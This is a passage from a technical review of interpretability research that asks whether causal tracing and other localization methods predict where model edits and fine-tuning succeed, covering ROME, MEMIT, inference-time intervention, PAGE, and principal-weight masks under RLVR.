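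| Editing problem | Input | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal prompt | Raise the probability of a false answer |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Lower the probability of the true answer |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Raise the probability of the true answer |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Raise the probability of the true answer |

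Across the four variants added to error injection, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest gain was in fact forcing with the two fine-tuning methods, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance. A relationship is most likely in fact forcing because it shares both its noisy input and its target with causal tracing, but fact forcing has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, an engineer would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

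Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, when they localized facts by zeroing activations, and when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts and neighbouring facts. Their fine-tuning runs are the most relevant to predicting weight changes because they use an ordinary optimizer. These runs show that many restricted updates can install the same fact, much as training either weight alone reached the target in the two-weight model. They leave open which layers an unrestricted run would change, and they cover short English statements of fact in models that are small by current standards.

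### Retrieved, stored or overridden

One defence of localization is that causal tracing finds where the model retrieves a fact or carries it forward, while the weights that store the fact may be elsewhere. Hase and colleagues accept much of this argument. Tracing restores activations, so it measures where information about the fact is present during a run, which may not be the best place to change a weight.

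If that is the problem, a better account of storage should lead to better edits. Guo and colleagues' experiments on athletes and their sports partly support this. Retraining the layers that look up the fact produced more robust changes than retraining the components that causal tracing selected. This defence of localization therefore means giving up causal tracing as a guide to where to edit.

Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three differently worded prompts, using the tool for inspecting edits layer by layer that they present in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. The effect peaked at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for the third. If the fact were stored in one layer, rewording the prompt should not move the peak, so the peaks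 probably depend partly on how the model processes the sentence.

A successful edit might also override a fact without altering it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can outweigh information that the model accumulates over five or ten others. Benz and colleagues give a possible example. They projected the residual stream after each layer onto the vocabulary to rank the possible next tokens at that depth. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, a link to South Africa first appeared at layer 39 for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", where "Cape" was the eighth most likely token. "South" became the most likely at layer 42.

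They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. "Germany" was the top token by layer 24, 15 layers before any trace of the original country appeared in the unedited model. Editing layer 7, where causal tracing peaked, gave similar results. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

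This is one prompt in one old model, and the projection can miss information that the middle layers hold in another form. ROME also optimizes v* to make the new answer likely, so we would expect an unusually strong early signal. Still, the example fits overriding much better than replacement.

Whether overriding counts against locate-then-tune depends on the purpose of the edit. An engineer who only wants a different answer can get it without changing the weights that store the old fact, but has more reason to look for those weights if the goal is to remove the fact. In Guo and colleagues' relearning tests, the old facts came back more readily after edits to the components chosen by causal tracing than after edits to the lookup layers.

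### The best edit at a random location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness, which is broader than a single fact. They began with inference-time intervention (ITI). This method uses true-or-false classifiers, like those in Yin and colleagues' static ranking, to select attention heads, then adds a fixed vector to each selected head as the model generates text.

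Wang and Veitch compared the 16 heads that ITI selects, out of 1,024 in Alpaca 7B, with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and informativeness. With ITI's own vectors, the selected heads did far better than the random sets, which often had no noticeable effect.

But ITI takes both the location and the vector from the same activations. A head whose activations separate true from false answers poorly also gets a noisy vector, so the comparison tests the quality of the vectors along with the choice of heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit that each location allows. They trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers with an objective called IPO, which raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the untruthful one up to a set margin. For each layer they trained a rank-one LoRA update to the attention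 output matrix, written so that it acts as an edit to individual heads:

new residual stream = old residual stream + ⟨a, o⟩ · Σ W_h b_h

Here o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, W_h is the slice of the output matrix for head h, and b_h is the vector that the edit adds at that head. The product ⟨a, o⟩ scales the edit according to the current activations. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to chosen heads by fixing b_h at zero for all the others.

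Training the selected 16 heads this way worked about as well as training all 1,024. Training the same random sets that had looked useless under ITI often worked just as well. By the usual standard, the first result alone would be excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched training on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier.

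Restricting the edit to a single head constrains only b, the vectors that the edit adds, while a can still draw on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head can therefore use information from a more informative head in the same layer. The experiment shows that the edit can enter the residual stream at an arbitrary place, but it does not show that the information controlling the edit can come from anywhere.

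Location still mattered, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of full training, but the classifiers failed to identify the heads that would work. This helps to reconcile the result with LoFiT's advantage over random heads on TruthfulQA, because LoFiT chose its heads by a short round of training instead of with classifiers. LoFiT's fixed vectors also make it harder to compensate for a poorly chosen head. However, Wang and Veitch's selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores given answers instead of writing its own.

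### The test on newer models

Many editing methods still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), a method for editing facts across different kinds of task, traces each model and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also compares MEMIT's performance on 1,000 facts in eight candidate groups of layers.

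Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in masked diffusion models. Unlike GPT-J, these models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. Park and Jo moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through the layers of two such models and ranked its positions by editing success and by tracing effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded.

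Park and Jo also located the facts in Dream with gradients and by zeroing MLP outputs, and both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing. A poor localization method therefore does not explain the result for Dream. The methods agreed on where recall happens, but editing succeeded over a wider range of layers. The result for LLaDA does not overturn Hase and colleagues' finding, because Park and Jo compared averages over separate sets of facts. Their test doesn't show whether tracing can be used to choose a layer for a particular fact. In the end, they selected the layers for every model by trying out edits.

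Choosing a separate layer for each fact may improve editing only slightly. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a corrected version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. On most of their five datasets, using one fixed layer for all facts came within a few points of using the best layer for each. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, for which they also report results for the layer chosen by causal tracing. The table gives the accuracy of the edited answers in per cent.

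| Layer used on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Best fixed layer | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9 | 68.2 |

The comparison is biased towards the fixed layer, because Datta and colleagues selected it on the same facts they used for the test. When they chose layers on separate data, these usually performed well too. To avoid trial edits, they also propose ranking the layers using gradients for the old and new answers, computed on a sample of facts. The layers selected this way beat those chosen by causal tracing, with less computation. Inspecting the unedited model can therefore help predict where an edit will work, provided the measurement includes the intended change as well as the existing fact.

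Choosing which layers to edit by tracing can still work better than a poor default choice. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an editor for Gemma 3 succeeded on 95.2% of edits in layers chosen by tracing and on 94.8% in the last three layers. On a more detailed test of whether the edit generalized, the scores were 75.0% and 70.9%, respectively. The last layer was also the only layer where ROME had failed in GPT-J.

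An edit can fail even when it is made in a good location. Park and Jo found that edits to LLaDA often failed when the new answer was several tokens long. The edits had been optimized with MEMIT only for a fully blank answer, but LLaDA fills in one token at a time, so it also has to predict from half-finished answers. When Park and Jo included half-finished answers in the optimization, keeping the same layers and number of optimization steps, success on four-token answers rose from 39% to 73%.

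### Long streams of edits

Most of these experiments test the model after one edit or one batch of edits. Someone who maintains a deployed model would need to add new facts as they arrive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one after another in several models. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, had failed by about 2,000 edits. The model lost the edited facts and much of its general language ability. MEMIT still worked when it wrote all 10,000 facts in a single batch.

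The batch and the stream changed the same layers, so location cannot explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to growth in the weights. Their upper bound on the size of the edited matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each edit protects the earlier keys, as in AlphaEdit. They derived an update rule that, after every edit, gives the same matrix as one batch of all the edits so far, and for this rule the bound stays constant. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with this rule, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edits, but for only 49.0% of paraphrased questions. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000.

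Even a single edit can ruin a model. Benz and colleagues used the original ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first and only token of the subject. The denominator in ROME's formula was far outside its usual range, which made the update about a thousand times larger than normal. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. A later correction to how ROME computes the key prevents this without moving the edit to another layer.

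Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, argue that work on model editing has concentrated on what to write and neglected which inputs should trigger it, which they call the address problem. A change to someone's birthplace should affect every wording of the birthplace question but not questions about the person's employer, though both kinds of question pass through the same weights. Their method adds a trained gate for each edit inside one MLP layer, so that the new output appears only when the activations match.

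Li and colleagues compared editing methods on streams of 839 to 1,301 facts in three models. After the CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama 2 7B gave the new answer for 5.6% of facts and Qwen3 8B for 85.9%. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer for 98.2%, but only 32.5% of its answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. ALOE scored at least 95.5% on the edited facts and at least 98.1% on unrelated prompts in every test. However, ALOE's gates were often too narrow, and the edits carried over to only 22% to 47% of paraphrases.

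### Doubts about side effects

The claim that many layers serve equally well for an edit depends on a reliable measure of the damage an edit does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the standard measures are poor. These often compare the edited model's answers with a fixed answer key, regardless of what the model said before the edit. In a sample of 2,000 zsRE questions, only about 33% of the unedited Llama 3 8B's answers agreed with the key, and only 0.5% of those matched its wording exactly.

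A more lenient measure, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks each next token, has the opposite fault. Llama 3 still scored 37.6% on questions where its own answer disagreed with the key, almost as much as the 40.6% it scored where the two agreed. Given "Massachusetts", for example, the model can predict "Institute of Technology" without any information about the person in the question. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead. Their measures tracked the strength of an editor's protection against side effects much more closely than the usual ones did.

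Success rates may also be overstated. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites evidence that they fall sharply under test conditions closer to real use.

Hase and colleagues' measure of side effects avoids the problem with the answer key because it compares the model before and after the edit. But it tracks only the probability of the new false answer on prompts about similar subjects, so it would miss any other change that an edit in the wrong layer made to those answers. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about whether an edit succeeds than about whether its location affects what else it changes.

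## The case that the training process decides, and can be forecast

If a model cannot do a task, patching it on that task measures whatever the model does instead, and an engineer who then trains only the high-scoring components may freeze the ones the new skill needs. Chen and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the engineer needs to locate the circuit before training, but it appears only afterwards. They use the direction of the first training steps to forecast which components will matter. Some reinforcement learning researchers argue that the structure of the pretrained weights and the kind of training also affect where a model learns. On both accounts, forecasting where a model will change requires modeling how it learns as well as how it works now.

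Static localization can rank a component last even when every solution has to go through it. In the two-weight model y = w2·w1·x, suppose that w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, so the output is always zero. Let the component under test be h = w1·x, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. Its attribution score is the difference in its activation between the two inputs, which is 2, times the output's sensitivity to it, which is w2 = 0. The score is therefore 0, which puts h at the bottom of the ranking, although x can affect y only through h.

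Suppose that a tiny training step raises w2 to 0.01, while w1 stays at 2 because its gradient is still zero. The score of h rises to 0.02, still far below the 0.3 of an unrelated component. A step 50 times as large in the same direction would raise w2 to 0.5 and the score to 1.0, which puts h ahead. Chen and colleagues make this kind of extrapolation for every part of a language model.

### Extrapolating from a brief training run

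Their method, forward-looking localization, has five steps:

1. Train a copy of the model for one pass over a random 1% of the training data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The resulting weight change, Δθ, gives the direction in which training sets out.
2. Compute the attribution score E of each weight or component in the original model.
3. Estimate S, the gradient of E with respect to the model's weights.
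4. Use S to predict what E would be after a change K times as large as Δθ. Do this for ten random values of K and average the results.
5. Rank the scores. Then either train only the top 20% of individual weights, or give every matrix a LoRA adapter with a rank between 1 and 32, set by its place in the ranking, with an average of 8.

The prediction in the fourth step is

E_final ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

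where θ stands for all the original weights. S has two parts, because E is a product. One is the effect of the weight change on the gap between clean and corrupted activations, and the other is its effect on the output's sensitivity to the activation. The second part involves second derivatives, which are expensive, so Chen and colleagues approximate it by subtracting the original model's gradients from those of the briefly trained copy. Averaging S at the two ends of the path is the trapezoidal rule for approximating an integral. In the example above, the formula gives ½(2 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.0, which is exactly right.

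Since S is the gradient of E, the formula approximates the attribution score of a model whose weights are θ + K·Δθ. An analyst could instead add K·Δθ to the weights and run attribution patching on the resulting model. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their formula with this simpler procedure, so it isn't clear what advantage the formula has.

The extrapolation follows a straight line, but real training can change direction. In a test on one task, a trial run on 1% of the data predicted the fully trained model's top components better than longer runs on 10% or 20%. Trials on only one or two examples were less reliable.

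### The ablation on Mistral-7B

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The tasks were true-or-false logic, a set of language-understanding tasks and multiple-choice arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version that trains individual weights.

| Weights trained | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.27 | 94.03 | 15.66 |
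| Random selection | 88.31 | 95.03 | 43.77 |
| Top 20% in the original model (static) | 87.49 | 95.52 | 55.83 |
| Top 20% in the briefly trained copy (probing) | 92.76 | 96.10 | 87.16 |
| Top 20% by extrapolation | 98.51 | 96.31 | 98.79 |

On arithmetic, the choice of weights made a large difference. Static localization beat random selection by 12 points, and extrapolation beat static localization by 43. Brief training alone (probing) accounted for 31 of those 43 points. It accounted for nearly all of the gain in the LoRA version, where the scores were 83.52% for static localization, 99.60% for probing and 100% for extrapolation. Chen and colleagues report that extrapolation helps more on harder arithmetic, with up to seven digits or six operations, where the accuracy of the other two methods fell steeply.

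Placement hardly mattered for language understanding, where all five scores were within 2.3 points of each other. On logic, static localization did slightly worse than random selection.

Training all the weights reached only 15.66% accuracy on arithmetic questions with seven options, where guessing would give 14.3%. Training on 10,000 simple sums should do better than that. All the runs used the same learning rate, and freezing a random 80% of the weights raised accuracy by 28 points, which suggests that full training was unstable or badly tuned. The 83-point gap between full training and extrapolation is therefore poor evidence about which weights need to change. The comparison with random selection is fairer because both methods train the same number of weights, but each set of weights may still need its own learning rate.

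The full-training result also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Chen and colleagues use the fully fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the ideal one, including for arithmetic, partly because it performs the target task well. In the LoRA half of the ablation, a row also labeled "full-parameter" has an arithmetic score of 71.83%, though it may actually describe LoRA with equal ranks.

The language-understanding figures don't match either. The method scores 96.31% and 97.55% in the ablation but 86.31% and 87.55% in the paper's main comparison, exactly ten points lower both times. Another table gives 97.55% as the score on SST-2, a sentiment task and one of five tasks in the set. The ablation may cover only SST-2, or one of the tables may contain a typo. The arithmetic score for probing, 87.16%, also matches the main comparison's score for a different method, based on Guo and colleagues' work.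 This could be a coincidence, but the exact figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

The tasks are also narrow. Every answer is a single token, which makes attribution scores easy to define. One question is 80 plus 29, with the options "#####", "dnfidlg", 378, 54942, 388, 109 and 4. A model could eliminate most of these without adding correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet extend to the long answers that ordinary instruction training requires.

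### Forecast or rehearsal

The brief training run uses the same task, loss function and optimizer as the training it is meant to predict. Attribution patching then uses the results to rank the model's components. Chen and colleagues report that even for the highest-ranked components, the original attribution score was at least ten times smaller than the term that extrapolation added. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the direction of training and very little on what the component does in the original model.

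An engineer would also have to choose a value for K. Chen and colleagues found suitable ranges by comparing their predictions with the circuits of fully fine-tuned models, which would not be available in a real forecast. But the ranges depended on how well the model could already do the task. K between 10 and 80 worked for tasks on which the model started near zero accuracy, while tasks it could already do needed K below 10. An engineer could therefore choose a range for a new task without fully training the model first. The exact value seems not to matter much, since a single random K from the right range lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on the three tasks they checked.

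A more direct test is whether the forecast identifies the components that matter after full training. Chen and colleagues compared the top 50 components on four small tasks that interpretability researchers often study, such as working out which of two people receives an object.

| Method | Average overlap with the top 50 after full training |
|---|---|
| Static | 21% |
| Probing | 21% |
| Extrapolation | 31% |

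With more than 2,000 components, chance would give an overlap below 3%, so all three methods have some predictive power. But extrapolation still missed about two thirds of the components, even with K chosen from ranges that favoured a high overlap. Probing did no better than static localization here, although it had been a far better guide to training for arithmetic, so a good set of weights to train need not match the circuit that full training produces.

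One could separate the effect of mechanistic knowledge from that of the brief trial run by ranking the same weights by gradient size alone during that run. The ablation does not include this control. The main comparison includes WAGLE, a gradient-based method for removing knowledge from models, which scored 66.39% on arithmetic, but WAGLE does not use the same trial run.

### Measuring the gradient before training

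Other researchers use gradients without tracing any mechanism. The method in *Aletheia* (2026) adds up each layer's gradient norms over five batches of training data and puts LoRA adapters only in the layers with the largest totals. The method in *LoRA-GA²* (2026) updates the full weight matrices for several steps, saves the gradients, restores the original weights, and uses the average gradient to set each adapter's rank and starting values.

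Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, take no trial steps at all. Their score, PAGE (Projected Adapter Gradient Energy), estimates how strong a gradient a LoRA adapter would receive at its first step. Only matrix B receives a gradient then, and averaging over the random starting values of A gives

PAGE = s²r / (3·d_in) × the average of ‖G_i‖² over the examples

Here r is the adapter's rank, s = α/r is its scale, d_in is the length of the matrix's input, and G_i is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the frozen matrix. The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. If every adapter has the same rank and scale, the ranking depends only on the gradients and d_in.

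Using 32 examples, Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix dominated the scores. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP down matrix in layer 6 had 15% to 18% of the total score across all 252 candidates on one dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant matrix was the down matrix in layer 1. The same matrix ranked first on general instructions, conversations, mathematics and code, and it stayed first throughout training.

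Both factors in the gradient, the input and the error signal (the loss's sensitivity to the output), are large in these matrices. A single neuron supplies more than 90% of the input's energy, meaning the sum of its squared values. The error signal is strong because the layers are early. In Llama, its square falls 940-fold between the first layer and the last. The down matrix in Qwen's first layer receives a stronger error signal than the one in layer 6, but its largest input has 274 times less energy.

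PAGE therefore makes its forecast without any knowledge of how the model performs the task. It does run a small part of the training, since it computes the first gradient on real training examples, but the task hardly affects the result. PAGE also doesn't forecast which weights unrestricted training would change most, because with Adam, a matrix with large gradients does not necessarily change more than the others.

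Zhang and colleagues then trained a single adapter in the dominant matrix, with 0.7% as many parameters as ordinary LoRA, and it improved Llama about as much on two benchmarks. After training on code, Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 56.7% to 65.9%, the same as with adapters throughout the model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 43.2% to 48.2%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary LoRA.

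After general instruction training, Llama averaged 58.2% over six tests with ordinary LoRA, 61.8% with the single adapter and 61.0% with no training. Ordinary LoRA may have done worse than the single adapter because it did more damage, since a method that changes less has an advantage when training makes the model worse.

To test placement more directly, they put adapters of the same rank in other matrices of Llama.

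| Adapter placement | PAGE relative to the highest | Average over seven tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Down matrix, layer 1 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 0 | 0.58 | 61.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 1 | 0.52 | 59.6 |
| Value matrix, layer 9 | 0.11 | 57.4 |
| Attention output matrix, layer 11 | 0.11 | 55.8 |

The scores fall as PAGE falls. The untrained model averages 60.0% on the same tests, so three of the five placements were worse than no training. This is encouraging for PAGE, but five placements are too few to distinguish it from simpler rules. The low-scoring matrices are also the deeper ones, and the table includes no down matrix from another layer. A rule such as "train an early layer" would have predicted much the same order.

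### Principal weights

If the pretrained weights determine where training is easy, a forecast needs no training examples. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the pretrained weights largely determine this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce example answers written in advance.

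Their argument uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The size of each piece is its singular value, and the largest pieces act along the matrix's principal directions. To find the principal weights, one adds up only the k largest pieces and selects the positions with the largest entries in the result. For example, take this matrix:

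| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

The block of threes forms a piece of size 6, and the 5 forms a piece of size 5. With k = 1, the four threes are principal weights and the 5 is not, although it is the largest number in the matrix.

The idea of training only the principal weights comes from supervised training. In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), this method averaged 84.66% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 83.53% for full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues predicted that it would be a bad choice for RLVR.

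### Why reinforcement learning might avoid them

The first part of their explanation is that each RLVR step can change the model's behaviour only slightly. Training reweights answers that the model already gives, and common algorithms also limit how much the probability of each token can change. This keeps the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the old and new output probabilities, below some small limit κ. Zhu and colleagues call this the KL anchor. For a small weight change Δ, it implies approximately

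½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ κ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. In a direction where F has the value f, the step can be at most √(2κ/f) long. If κ is 0.02, a step can be 0.2 long where f is 1, but only 0.02 where f is 100. The limit thus leaves more room in flat directions, where the output responds weakly.

The second part concerns the geometry of the pretrained matrices. If a step changes a matrix by ΔW, the angle Θ by which its top k directions turn satisfies

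sin Θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ_k

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the greatest length ΔW can give a vector of length 1, and γ_k is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. No singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖, so small steps preserve the main structure of the matrix. Zhu and colleagues infer that RLVR will favour flat directions away from the principal ones. They add that low-precision storage then hides many of the smallest changes.

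The mathematics isn't enough to support that inference. Its bounds on rotation apply to any small update, including a small SFT step. They limit how far one step can turn the principal directions, but not how far thousands of steps can. They also don't determine the direction in which the reward moves the weights. Principal weights are only a proxy for the sensitive directions, used because measuring sensitivity directly took too much computation.

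The case therefore depends on experiments. In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, RLVR barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them much more. The weights RLVR changed also overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance.

### Training through a mask

Zhu and colleagues tested the forecast by computing masks from a pretrained model's weights, then running RLVR with all weights outside the mask frozen. They used a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

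| Weights free to train | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small in magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Not principal, or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as predicted. The non-principal mask is the fairest comparison because it trains the same number of weights, and it scored about 1.5 points higher at both stages. Training the 74% of weights that were small or not principal came within 0.2 points of full training after 500 steps. This mask also matched full training most closely in how far the model's output probabilities drifted from their starting point, which happened more slowly with the principal mask.

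The location of the chosen weights made little difference. A random mask of the same size trailed the chosen mask by only 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. The later gap comes almost entirely from one test, AIME24, which has 30 competition problems. On the other three tests, the two masks were within 0.4 points of each other. The chosen mask did better, as predicted, but most of the weights in this model seem to be interchangeable.

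These masks are based on how the weights are arranged and on a theory of how a particular kind of training acts on them. They need no training data or trial steps, so they are not a trial run of fine-tuning. They also don't describe a mechanism in the usual sense, because the mask is the same whether the model is about to learn algebra or programming.

The training signal matters to that theory. Training the principal weights worked well for SFT in LIFT but poorly for RLVR here, so the starting weights alone can't determine which weights are best to train. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and LIFT updates its choice of weights during training. A stronger test would train the same model with the same masks under both SFT and RLVR.

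### Rotating the weights without changing the function

RLVR runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights, even when their data and algorithms differ. Zhu and colleagues also tried to show that the pretrained geometry causes this pattern. In one layer of Qwen3 4B, they multiplied the value and output matrices by matching rotations that cancel out in their product, which left the model's behaviour unchanged. In another layer, they rotated the matrices and shuffled the order of the heads.

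After RLVR, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern.

The experiment shows that a model's function does not determine which individual weights will change, but it is weaker evidence for Zhu and colleagues' account of principal directions. Rotating a weight matrix preserves its singular values and rotates its principal directions. With plain gradient descent, the weight update would rotate in the same way and have exactly the same effect on the model, but its largest entries could be in different positions. Shuffling the heads also moves their weights, so a position-by-position comparison would show less overlap even if the same heads changed. Zhu and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. They could test their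 account better by rotating the updates back before comparing them.

Even when RL changes separate models at the same positions, the changes may differ. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the updates of separate RL-trained models layer by layer and concludes that they do not converge on shared principal directions, as those of SFT models do. A forecast of where RLVR will change a model may therefore reveal little about what the changes will be.

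### Starting an adapter in the principal directions

If RLVR works best away from the principal directions, an adapter that starts in those directions should do badly. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that moves the r largest singular components of each weight matrix into the adapter and freezes the rest. The model's output is unchanged at first, but training then acts directly on the principal directions.

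Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on the same 1.5-billion-weight model, training for 200 steps with three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA remained more stable. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 3B. The results fit the forecast they had derived from the difference between RLVR and SFT.

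Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a longer comparison on the same DeepSeek model, with over 1,000 training steps, in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They also included MiLoRA, which resembles PiSSA but puts the smallest pieces of each matrix into the adapter. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No RLVR | 40.5 |
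| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |

PiSSA's collapse agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results, but MiLoRA's does not fit their explanation. By that explanation, MiLoRA should have suited RLVR because it starts as far from the principal directions as possible, yet it lost more than half of the model's original accuracy. Yin and colleagues also attribute the failures to training in the principal directions. A simpler possibility is that much of the trouble comes from something PiSSA and MiLoRA share, such as starting with nonzero values in both adapter matrices, whereas LoRA starts with zeros in B. Until someone tests the starting values separately from the choice of directions, PiSSA's failure only weakly supports the geometric forecast.

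## Does fine-tuning reuse existing mechanisms or move them?

Static localization assumes that components that matter before training will still matter afterwards. The first studies to test this found that mechanisms mostly stay in place, while a 2026 study that followed circuits throughout training found a lot of movement. The studies disagree partly about what counts as movement.

### Entity tracking

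Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama 7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for instance "The apple is in Box F", and ends with a question such as "Box F contains the". They compared the original model with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on arithmetic without LoRA. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection to boxes. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

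To find the circuit, they used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. This identified 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average, left all the MLP blocks in place, and measured how well the model performed. They repeated this test with the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

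| Model | Whole model | Only the 72 heads found in Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna | 67 | 65 |
| Goat | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%, so the old circuit survived fine-tuning. It even did better in the arithmetic models than the whole of Llama 7B. But it accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and 6 of FLoat's. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred others that an analyst who had studied only Llama 7B would have missed.

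The new heads did the same jobs as the old ones. In all four models, some heads find the right box's position in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. Copying only the last group's outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama 7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model.

This identifies the step at which the improvement appears, but not the weights that produced it, because a head's output also improves when its inputs do. The experiment left the MLP blocks in place, so it can't show whether their part in the task changed. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that more of both are needed to know whether the result is typical.

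### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, appears in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

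Models that had seen very little counting of *b* in pretraining seem to have learned this shortcut, since they did well only on strings where it worked. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count *a* and made them worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. They could also read the number of *a*s from the models' activations with a simple classifier, even when the models no longer gave that number as their answer.

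They then trained the models to count *a* again. A model with a wrapper needed about 3,000 steps, and one pretrained on plenty of both letters needed between 100 and 1,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500.

The learning rate affects how thin the wrapper is. The pattern was clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, fine-tuning sometimes altered the old computation as well. Jain and colleagues saw this directly in a transformer with easily readable attention, which they had compiled from a hand-written program. The transformer's attention shifted away from *a* only at the higher rate, and only when the data offered no shortcut.

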